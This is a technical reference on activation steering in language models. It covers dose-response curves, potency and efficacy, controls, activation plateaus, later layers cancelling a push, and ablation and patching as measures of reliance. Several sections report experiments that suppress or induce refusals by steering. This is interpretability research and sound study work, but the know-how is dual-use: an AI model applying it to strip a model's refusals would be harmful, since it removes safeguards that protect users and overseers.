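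Changing the measure of success was enough to remove the significant rise, even with raw units and an arbitrary layer. Calibrating the dose did not lower the estimated slope. Wu and colleagues conclude that the trend needed all of the crude choices together. These results fit that conclusion, but the intervals are too wide for the decomposition to show how much each choice contributed. They attribute the extra width to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the prompts should widen an interval by about 40% at most, but this one is eight times as wide as in the main analysis.

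The audit establishes that the same raw coefficient can produce a push more than twice as large, relative to the norm, in one model as in another from the same family. Wu and colleagues also caution that pushes equal to the same fraction of the norm may not have the same effect inside two models.

### The shape of the curve

Once the unit is fixed, the next step is to test a range of strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, derives the expected shape of the resulting curve for a model much simpler than a transformer. The model stores one vector for each context and turns it into scores for the next token, with no layers in between.

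They also assume that a concept is a set of tokens, that no token belongs to two concepts, and that each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is assumed to be more likely after a context that shares its concept, and nothing else about the context affects its probability. Finally, they assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

Let $p(z)$ be the probability of token $z$ in some context. Let $M(z)$ be the token's average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after contexts without it. Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-of-means vector gives

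$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

(This compact form is a restatement, not the paper's notation.) A token gains probability while its $M$ is above the steered average of $M$, and loses it afterwards. Since the average rises with $\alpha$, most tokens rise and then fall. The target concept as a whole keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve. For a concept containing $|C|$ tokens, the average change in probability per token is

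$$\Delta p(C \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{2|C|}\left(\tanh\frac{\nu(\alpha) + r}{2} - r'\right)$$

where $\tanh$ is a standard S-shaped function running from $-1$ to $1$. The constants $r$ and $r'$ depend on the context, and so does $\nu(\alpha)$, which stretches the dose axis. One coefficient can therefore land on the steep part of the curve for one prompt and on the flat part for another.

They use cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, for the cost of steering. For small pushes it rises by

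$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\text{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that might follow. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself, because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss and a small step either way makes it worse. Halving a small push cuts its cost to a quarter, while the desired effect falls only by about half.

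Real transformers differ in one way that matters a great deal at high doses: they normalise the residual stream before computing the output. If a researcher steers every position, then as $\alpha$ grows the output scores approach

$$y(\alpha) \to \text{LN}(\pm v)\,W^\top$$

where LN is layer normalisation (the rescaling to a standard length), $W$ is the matrix that converts activations into token scores, and the sign is that of $\alpha$. The steering vector swamps everything else, and the prompt no longer affects the output. A reversal near this limit would happen on any prompt, so its threshold can't measure how the model was handling the prompt in question.

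Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. For the concept curve, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge model marked whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped; the exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths.

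The curve also depends on how the output is measured. A concept's tokens can gain a lot of probability before any of them appears in a sample, so a threshold based on sampled text can fall at a higher steering strength than one based on probabilities. Wu and colleagues' contrast between target and control words peaked at a low to intermediate strength, then declined as stronger steering degraded the model's output. An S-curve levels off instead of declining, so anyone fitting one has to stop before the decline.

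### Fitting the curve: potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's efficacy, the largest effect it can produce, from its potency, how small a dose produces a given share of that effect. The same distinction applies to steering, and measuring the effect at only one steering strength cannot separate the two.

Suppose a vector changes a chat model's answers at a rate of $0.9\alpha/(\alpha + 10)$. In one agent the vector is less potent, and the rate is $0.9\alpha/(\alpha + 20)$. In another it is less efficacious, with $0.6\alpha/(\alpha + 10)$. At $\alpha = 10$ the chat model changes 45% of its answers and both agents change 30%. Someone who tested only that dose would report that steering works two-thirds as well in either agent. At $\alpha = 40$ the chat model reaches 72%, the first agent 60% and the second 48%. To change 70% of answers takes a strength of 35 in the chat model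 and 70 in the first agent, and no strength is enough in the second. (These figures are invented.)

Pinto found the same problem in real models. The experiments induced or suppressed refusals, first in ordinary chat and then with the same model working as an agent, which reasons, calls tools and reads the results in a loop. An earlier paper by Pinto had summarised the difference with a gain ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at a single dose. A ratio above 1 was supposed to show that a model amplified steering, and a ratio below 1 that the model weakened it.

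Pinto tests a range of steering strengths and fits a logistic curve with four parameters: a starting level, a final level, a steepness and a midpoint. The midpoint is the strength that produces half of the full effect. Pinto treats a change in midpoint between chat and agent settings as a shift in potency, and separately measures whether the output is still coherent.

| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent ÷ chat | Gain ratio across doses |
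|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress | 17.88 | 12.38 | −5.50 (−7.85 to −3.18) | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress | 17.05 | 6.19 | −10.86 (−15.81 to −4.61) | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.37 (−13.73 to −10.88) | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.24 (−1.30 to 0.82) | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
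| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2319.8 | 1433.7 | −886.1 (−945.4 to −806.5) | 0.62 | not scored |
| Starling-7B, suppress (rejected) | 7.31 | 6.94 | −0.37 (−1.21 to 0.49) | 0.95 | not scored |
| OLMo-2-7B, induce (rejected) | 16.70 | 37.11 | +20.42 (18.86 to 21.77) | 2.22 | not scored |

All five scored cases were amplifiers at one dose and attenuators at another. When both models were steered to refuse, Llama had a gain ratio of 1.00 at a dose of 9 and Qwen2.5-7B had one of 1.04 at a dose of 53, with overlapping intervals. Yet Llama needed stronger steering as an agent than in chat, while Qwen needed much weaker steering as an agent.

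The raw shifts are in each model's own units, so Gemma's shift of $-886$ can't be compared directly with Qwen's $-12$. As ratios, the two shifts are almost the same. Across the six accepted cases, the largest chat midpoint was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each midpoint by its model's residual norm reduced that ratio to 21.7.

Llama's midpoint was higher with the agent prompts than with the chat prompts, and none of three measured differences between the settings explains the rise. The agent prompts had residual norms 9% to 14% smaller, which would lower the midpoint in every model. Unsteered activations also aligned differently with the steering direction in the two settings, but correcting for this still predicted a lower midpoint for Llama, as did the extra movement per unit of strength in its agent prompt. A threshold can evidently shift between settings for reasons other than the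 projection of the unsteered activations onto the steering direction or the size of the push.

The OLMo case that Pinto rejected would have been the largest rise in the table. With the model as an agent, its response to steering reached 0.995 at a dose of 30, where only 23% of its outputs were coherent. At 43, the next dose tested, 1% were coherent and the response had dropped to $-0.005$. The fitting procedure fitted a descending curve to this drop and put the midpoint at 37, an untested dose. A simpler method, finding where the observed responses first crossed one half, gave a shift of $-3.6$, in the opposite direction. Pinto concluded that the data could not identify a shift and used neither figure.

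Even in the accepted cases, the exact midpoints are uncertain. Fitting other reasonable curve shapes changed the estimated shift by up to a factor of three, but almost never changed its direction. Llama is the only accepted model whose midpoint rose, and when Pinto left out doses above the range judged valid, the interval for its shift included zero. The final levels of the chat and agent curves agreed closely, but Pinto does not infer equal efficacy from this, because a curve for suppressing refusal ends at zero refusals however many there were to suppress.

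These results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, so they deserve caution. Pinto is unusually open about failures, including an advance prediction that Gemma's midpoint would rise, when in fact it fell, and a measure meant to control for answer length that still correlated with it. The public data leave out the models' answers, so others can refit the curves but can't use those files to check the scoring. The argument against the gain ratio is more reliable than the results in the table, because it holds for any two curves that aren't proportional to each other.

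### Random directions and held-out choices

Adding a large vector in any direction may change an answer, so a threshold must be compared with results from random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. Pinto used at least five matched random directions for each case, across the whole range of doses, because a random vector may have no effect at a low dose and a large effect at a high one. The valid range ended where the real direction no longer separated the chat and agent settings better than random directions did.

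Random directions are a weak control by themselves. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so a concept direction can easily have a larger effect. Wu and colleagues' stricter control requires the direction for another concept to reverse the effect. If adding the Tokyo direction also raised the probability of "Paris", the Paris direction might mostly be pushing the model toward cities in general.

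Researchers should also choose the layer and strength using different examples from those on which they report the result. In Wu and colleagues' data, a measure of how well single neurons picked out concepts was about 6 on the examples used to select the neurons and about 2 on new ones. Similarly, if someone estimates a noisy threshold at each of 32 layers and reports the smallest, it will tend to be too small, and the behaviour will look more fragile than it is.

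Pinto gives an example from Agarwal (2026). One steering method won 71% of comparisons when the researcher picked the best strength for each pair of model and method, but its average effect at a fixed strength was $-0.004$. Pinto doesn't say how much of that gap is due to selection, because the paper did not publish the variances needed to calculate it.

The doses need planning. Pinto fits a curve only if there are at least five doses, the largest is at least four times the smallest, and they fall on both sides of the midpoint. In the earlier paper's data, 25 sets of doses covered both settings, and one of them met this standard. That paper reported no usable gain ratio for three families of models, but with better-chosen doses every case gave one.

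### Coherence limits and thresholds that nobody reached

A model that repeats one word has arguably stopped refusing without starting to comply. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a Paris direction at $c = 0.2$ produced a fluent story that included the Eiffel Tower. At $c = 0.35$, the model wrote "Parisian" over and over. Their main Qwen3 analysis used strengths from 0.25 to 4 and scored the log-probabilities of chosen words. These log-probabilities can still favour Paris at strengths well above the point where the model can no longer write about it.

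Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two steps. The researcher first finds a ceiling, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, and then picks the strength below it that has the strongest effect while keeping lost quality within a fixed limit. The same ceiling works for thresholds, so a reversal that happens only above it should count as "not reached".

Leaving out prompts whose answers didn't flip at any tested strength makes a model look easier to steer than it is. Suppose an experiment tests ten prompts at strengths up to 10. Six answers flip, at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the other four don't. The mean of the six known thresholds is 4.5, but the median for all ten prompts is 6.5, whether the missing thresholds are 11 or 1,000. A paper can report that median, along with the share of prompts that didn't flip and the largest strength tested. It can't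 report a mean for all ten, because the missing thresholds are unknown and some may not exist.

### Variation between inputs

Anti-steerable prompts, where steering has the opposite of the intended effect, have no threshold. Tan and colleagues drew attention to such prompts in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which they describe as the first study of how steerability varies between individual examples. They found that whether a vector carries over to new settings depends mostly on the dataset. Vectors also transferred less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed between the original setting and the new one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make a model do something it normally doesn't.

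*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of training prompt. All seven shifted answers the intended way on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Braun's thesis gives the figures for Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-way questions. Steering pushed 29% to 43% of test examples in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of training prompt. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was between 9.5% and 22.5% even in the six most steerable datasets.

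These figures come from one model released in 2023, steered at a single strength, and a tiny move in the wrong direction counts the same as a large one. Braun also found that vectors trained on different kinds of prompt had similar average effects, though some pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86). An example that responded well to one vector often responded poorly to another. A high threshold on a particular input may therefore depend on the prompts used to train the vector, and testing a second vector trained on different prompts would help to show whether it does.

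## Why models absorb some pushes and not others

Even a well-measured threshold can be high or low for reasons unrelated to how much the model normally uses the representation. It may be high because small changes to a normal activation have no effect, because the steering vector misses the direction the model uses, or because later layers cancel the push. It falls when the push also activates neighbouring features or acts directly on the output tokens.

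### Plateaus around normal activations

The linear model assumes that the first unit of steering does as much as the tenth. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that this assumption often fails. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded each prompt's activation at that token after the first layer, then ran the model on mixtures of the two.

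When the prompts called for different continuations, the output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, and then barely changed again. The output changed at a fairly steady rate for prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Janiak and colleagues called the flat areas stable regions, and later papers call them activation plateaus. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

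A plateau adds to the threshold. Suppose that the decision margin $M$ doesn't move until the push exceeds a width $w$, and then falls by $s$ per unit:

$$\alpha^* = w + \frac{M}{s}$$

In case B of the earlier worked examples, the margin was 3, the sensitivity 0.5 and the threshold 6. A plateau of width 12 would raise the threshold to 18. It would also change the result of ablation, because removing the component moves the activation by only 10, which is not enough to leave the plateau. (The formula and figures are this reference's own.)

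Janiak and colleagues measured how steep the boundary is. A steeper boundary is not necessarily farther away, so their results don't show that distance explains the resistance of larger models.

### Directions that leave the plateau sooner

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether some directions leave the plateau sooner than others. They rotated the activation towards a direction while keeping its length the same:

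$$h(\beta) = \cos\beta\; h + \sin\beta\;\|h\|\,\hat u$$

Here $\beta$ is the angle of rotation and $\hat u$ is the part of the direction perpendicular to $h$, scaled to length one. In the main experiment, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, on 30 five-token snippets of web text, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\beta$ at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement the weaker direction could produce, so that both would reach it.

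Next they rotated towards mixtures of two directions, $\cos\varphi\,\hat u_1 + \sin\varphi\,\hat u_2$, and fitted the breaking angles $\beta(\varphi)$ with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\beta(\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\sin\beta_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\beta(\varphi)\sin\varphi}{\sin\beta_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the breaking angles of the two directions alone. In this formula $p$ is an exponent, not the natural projection. The curve is a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at $p = 2$ and bulges towards a rectangle as $p$ grows. At $p = 2$, the model responds to a mixture as readily as to either direction alone, once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. Above 2, a mixture has to go farther.

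| Kind of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means between contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect (MELBO) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Difference of means between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
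| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

The randomly paired texts are the strictest control, because they are averaged in the same way as the contrasting prompts but share no concept. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions from contrasting prompts towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

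They interpret $p > 2$ as a sign of error correction. Many researchers think that models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, and each one creates a little noise along the others. In theory, a network that computes with overlapping features must suppress this noise while still responding to the features. At $p = 2$ the response is a quadratic form, which can't favour more separate directions than the activation has dimensions, but a higher exponent removes that limit.

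The evidence fits this account but does not prove it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus might instead reflect general robustness, or a tendency for later layers to return unusual activations to the normal range. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with a high $p$ that did not otherwise behave like features. So $p > 2$ seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

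The effect on thresholds looks small. If two directions have equal breaking angles, the formula gives an even mixture a breaking angle whose sine is $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as for either direction alone. At $p = 2.3$, the increase is about 5%. If the same formula holds for an even mixture of 100 features, the increase is 35%. The true exponent may be higher, since imperfect estimates of the features lower the measured one. In a toy network whose features were known, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. At $p = 3.4$, the mixture of 100 features would need about 2.6 times as large a push as a single feature.

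Differences in sensitivity can matter much more. On one measure of the output, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. $p$ does not reflect this difference because the formula rescales each direction by its own breaking angle. The snippets of web text also had no special connection to wealth, gender or the other concepts tested, so a strong response to a push towards "wealth" is weak evidence that the model was using the concept of wealth to process the text.

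### Vectors that miss their target

A threshold also rises when the steering vector is poorly aligned with the direction that changes the model's behavior. Suppose a model stops refusing once its activation moves 6 units along a direction $\hat f$, and a researcher's vector has a cosine of $c$ with $\hat f$. Each unit of steering then moves the activation only $c$ units along $\hat f$, so the threshold is $6/c$.

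| Cosine with $\hat f$ | Threshold | Sideways movement at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 29.4 |

The model is the same in every row. With a cosine of 0.2, nearly all of the push is perpendicular to the direction that affects refusal, and the text may become incoherent before the model stops refusing.

This invented example assumes that sideways movement doesn't affect the answer, which is probably too simple. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2B and Llama 2-7B towards 100 concepts. For each test prompt, they found a reference direction, which is the difference between an activation that expresses the concept and the prompt's original activation. They split the steering vector into a part along this direction and a sideways remainder, then shrank only the remainder.

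The concept appeared only at higher strengths, whereas an inert remainder would have left the required strength unchanged. The output also stayed coherent for longer. This may be because a single prompt gives a noisy reference direction, so the remainder still contained some of the concept. Gao and colleagues propose that the remainder helps on some prompts and hinders on others, depending on how the target concept overlaps with other concepts on each prompt.

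They also compared prompts in pairs, and pairs with similar reference directions were no more likely than other pairs to need similar strengths (a correlation of $-0.034$). Errors in measuring the strengths would weaken this correlation too, but the result is still a reason not to correct a threshold by simply multiplying it by the cosine.

### What later layers do to the push

Some evidence suggests that later layers cancel part of the push. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the steered and unsteered activations at each later layer. The difference along the injected direction shrank over these layers, and they describe the decay as exponential but don't give a rate. The cosine between the two activations also returned towards 1, but this is weaker evidence because it would happen even if the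 difference stayed the same size while both activations grew.

If each layer preserved 95% of the push, 36% would be left after 20 layers. A behaviour that depended on the remaining amount would then need 2.8 times the original push.

The decay may exaggerate the loss of influence, though, because other parts of the model can respond to the vector before it fades. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences. In every trial, each of the 32 attention heads at layer 3 changed its attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. The vector had already affected the information the model took from other positions, and shrinkage along the original direction doesn't undo that.

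Hahami and colleagues tested whether a model could tell which of ten sentences contained an injection. It was right up to 88% of the time when they injected at layer 2, but no better than chance from layer 11 on. One of their explanations is that the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. This fits the result better than their other explanation, attenuation, because a late injection passes through fewer layers and so should fade less.

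The same experiments show how a threshold can be misleadingly low. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, it favoured "NO" by 3.96 logits before any injection. Vectors added at layer 0 with strength 5 moved it 3.19 logits towards "YES". But the same vectors moved it 3.22 logits towards "YES" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

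A push of this kind could reverse many yes/no answers without affecting how the model represents the subject of the question. Researchers who use yes/no answers to find a threshold therefore need control questions on unrelated subjects.

### Help from neighbouring features

Khan and colleagues linked lower refusal thresholds to features with many near neighbours. They computed the density of neighbours from the sparse autoencoder's weights alone, so it is the same for every input and can't reflect how much the model uses a feature on a particular one.

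| Model and layer | Features tested | Threshold not reached | Median of reached thresholds | Rank correlation with density, reached only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | 3 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | 3 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | 3 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | 5 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | 5 | −0.188 |
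| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | 5 | −0.220 |

The pattern isn't universal. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation among features that reached the threshold was close to zero.

In the paper's tests on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, 59 of the 75 features never activated on 99 reference prompts drawn from the same safety benchmark as the test prompts. Only two of the 75 failed to reach the threshold of a ten-point rise in refusals, so at least 57 of the inactive features reached it. Removing a feature's contribution changes nothing on prompts where the feature is inactive, so these features closely resemble case C, in which a direction controls the answer without contributing to it.

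Khan and colleagues offer some evidence that a feature's neighbours add to the push. In the same Gemma-2-9B condition, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the refusal direction, about 3.4 times the average of 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. However, they defined the refusal direction as the average of the features selected for the experiment, so the comparison partly measures whether a feature lies in the same cluster as the other selected features.

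The thresholds are rough because Khan and colleagues tested only coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, so a reported threshold of 5 could really be anywhere between 3 and 5. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, 87 of the 88 thresholds reached were 2, 3 or 5. With so few values, density could help rank the features but could hardly predict their thresholds. Even where the rank correlation was strongest, a regression on all three of their measures explained about 2.5% of the variance in held-out data.

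The medians also leave out the features that never reached the threshold. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, the median of 5 covers only the 54 of 100 features that did. The median for all 100 would be among the five highest thresholds observed.

The keyword classifier that counted refusals found only 57.5% of them in a check of 160 completions, missing those without a stock phrase such as "I cannot". If it misses the same share at every strength, the true refusal rate has to rise by about 17 percentage points for the measured rate to rise by 10. Khan and colleagues reasonably conclude that their thresholds are probably too high.

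They also conclude that the true correlation with density is probably stronger, but this conclusion is less certain. It would follow if the classifier's misses were unrelated to density. But if crowded features tend to produce stock phrases, the classifier would make those features look easier to steer than they are.

### Alignment with the output vocabulary

Some pushes work because they act almost directly on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests this with the logit lens, which takes the matrix that turns final activations into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer. The paper measures how often the correct token gets the highest score. Across 24 families of two-answer concepts and five models, a family's highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect steering achieved.

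Models probably absorb some pushes and not others because some steering vectors affect the output directly. If the output matrix gives a vector a high score for "Paris", adding the vector raises the probability of "Paris" even if the remaining layers don't use it. In Gemma-2-2B, steering the model towards "Paris" on prompts about London worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13, where the logit lens never produced the right answer.

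A trained linear probe distinguished the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. On sequences such as the days of the week, a nonlinear probe recovered the next item at layer 5 with 91% accuracy, about 13 layers before the logit lens showed anything. The model completed 78% of these sequences correctly. The model may well rely on the information at layer 5, because later layers can convert it into an answer. A failure to steer at that layer therefore isn't evidence against reliance.

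The correlation is partly due to concepts with no alignment and no steering effect. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stays at 0.84 or above in three others. All the tasks also have one-token answers, which suit the logit lens.

Gender is an exception that remains poorly explained. The lens was right half the time, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. The paper says that a starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement, but the probability could still have risen by about 0.6.

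The difference in tasks explains why these results seem to conflict with those of Hahami and colleagues, whose injections worked only at early layers. A late push can directly raise the probability of a chosen next token, but the model can't report which sentence contains an injection unless enough layers remain to work it out. The layer with the lowest threshold therefore depends on the behaviour being measured, and a representation that seems easy to change in one experiment can seem hard to change in another.

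### Recovery after the push has worked

Sometimes steering succeeds at first, but the model then returns to its original task. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked models to explain ordinary things while adding an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. For each feature, they adjusted the strength until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model counted a new attempt only if the text explicitly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

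Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of its responses, and it both restarted and improved in 3.8% of all responses. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families restarted and improved in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Restarting differs from self-repair, in which later components silently make up for a part that a researcher has removed.

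The experiments point mainly to a separate correction process behind these recoveries, rather than to the model depending heavily on its representation of the question. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings that steering had produced. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

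An ablation experiment supports the same conclusion. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with the right or wrong question. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a relative fall of 25%. The rate of successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas it was 4.2% after ablating random features with similar activity.

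The average score of the first attempt hardly changed, at 26.3 before the ablation and 27.4 after it. So the push disrupted the model's answers about as much as before, but the model corrected itself less often afterwards. The 26 features explain only part of this self-correction, since three-quarters of the restarts still occurred without them. About half of the features were at least as active on matching answers as on mismatched ones, so it is hard to describe them all as detectors of off-topic text.

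McKenzie and colleagues see stronger evidence of internal resistance in the text that follows a restart. They scored the relevance of steered text from 447 recoveries. The model scored 8.7 with no help, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 in the text that naturally followed a correction. They infer that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement.

But their definition of a recovery requires the last attempt to score higher than the first, so the natural text was selected for success and the other continuations were not. That selection may explain some of the gap between 30.4 and 54.5. The wording of a correction may also keep the model on topic unusually well. The model must still use some representation of the question to answer it after a restart, but the recovery rate doesn't show how much it relied on that representation before the restart.

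Recovery can still change a threshold if the researcher scores the final attempt rather than the first. When McKenzie and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, while first-attempt scores stayed similar. The instruction would therefore raise a threshold based on the final attempt, even though steering disrupted the first attempt about as much as before.

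## Measuring reliance by removing or replacing the representation

A researcher can measure how much a model relies on a representation by removing it, or replacing it with another, and seeing how the output changes. These tests are closer to the definition of reliance than a steering threshold is. But the researcher has to choose what to put in the representation's place, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

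### Removing a direction

Directional ablation replaces an activation's projection $p$ along a direction $\hat v$ with a reference value $c$. The effect on the output measure $m$ is

$$R_c(x) = m(x) - m\big(x;\ do(p := c)\big), \qquad h' = h + (c - p)\,\hat v$$

Setting $c$ to zero tests what the model would do with no component along the direction. Setting it to the mean over a reference set tests what the model would do if the projection carried no information about this prompt. In resample ablation, the researcher takes $c$ from another prompt chosen at random and averages the results over many draws. This also removes the information about the prompt, but uses only values the model produces on its own.

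The measured effect can depend heavily on the replacement value. Suppose the projection is 24 on harmful requests and 20 on ordinary ones, and each unit adds 0.5 to the margin for refusing. On a harmful request, replacing 24 with the mean of the two groups, 22, lowers the margin by 1, and replacing it with the value from an ordinary request lowers it by 2. Replacing it with zero lowers the margin by 12, even though no prompt in either group has a projection near zero.

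Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. For a matched pair of prompts, they define the dose as

$$\lambda(c) = \frac{2(\mu - c)}{\Delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two prompts' values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own. A dose of 1 leaves the model unmodified, 0 puts the component at the midpoint, and $-1$ gives it the partner's value. In the invented example, zeroing is a dose of $-11$. Mean ablation is near 0 on average, but a pair of prompts that hardly differ can still receive a large dose, because $\Delta$ is in the denominator.

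A model may fail after a direction is zeroed because it relied on that direction, or because its later layers received an activation unlike any they normally process. Repeating the test with mean and resampled values helps separate these explanations, as does moving the activation the same distance along random directions.

A large effect shows that the output on these prompts depends on the component, given the replacement used. It doesn't show that the behaviour is located only there, as Joshi and colleagues point out. A small effect shows that the model doesn't need this component at this site, but the model may still rely heavily on the same information held elsewhere.

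### Patching and mediation

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a contrasting input. Let $m(x, h)$ be the output measure when the model runs on $x$ with the activation at some site set to $h$. Causal mediation analysis, which traces how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, distinguishes three effects of changing the input from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect} &= m(x', h(x')) - m(x, h(x)) \\
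\text{Indirect effect} &= m(x, h(x')) - m(x, h(x)) \\
\text{Direct effect} &= m(x', h(x)) - m(x, h(x))
\end{aligned}$$

The indirect effect is the change in the output when only the site behaves as if the input were $x'$. The direct effect is the change when the input becomes $x'$ but the site keeps its old value. To measure reliance on $x'$, the researcher runs the model on $x'$ and puts back the site's value from $x$:

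$$R(x') = m(x', h(x')) - m(x', h(x)) = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}$$

The indirect effect measures whether the site's value is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and $R(x')$ measures whether it is necessary. The two measures are equal if the effects of the model's parts add together, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose $x$ is a harmless request, $x'$ is a harmful one, and $m$ is 1 when the model refuses. Two parts of the model detect harm, and the researcher patches one of them.

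| How the two detectors combine | Total effect | Indirect effect (insertion) | Direct effect | Reliance (removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a model has two detectors of harmful requests and either is enough to trigger a refusal, inserting the harmful value into one causes a refusal, even though the model could refuse without that detector. If both are needed, inserting the value into one does nothing, even though removing it from that detector would end a refusal. Researchers who only insert the value, or only remove it, can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the model relies on a detector.

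The measured effect also depends on which positions are patched. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, gave a small Qwen model pairs of film reviews that differed in two words. Patching every position of a layer necessarily produced exactly the total effect, because later layers receive nothing else that differs between the two inputs. Patching either word alone at layer 2 had about half that effect, because the model could still use the other word. Patching part of a layer can also exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, patching just the adjective and the verb at layer 14 produced 120% of it. A weak effect at one token is therefore little evidence about the whole layer, and percentages from different sites needn't add up to 100.

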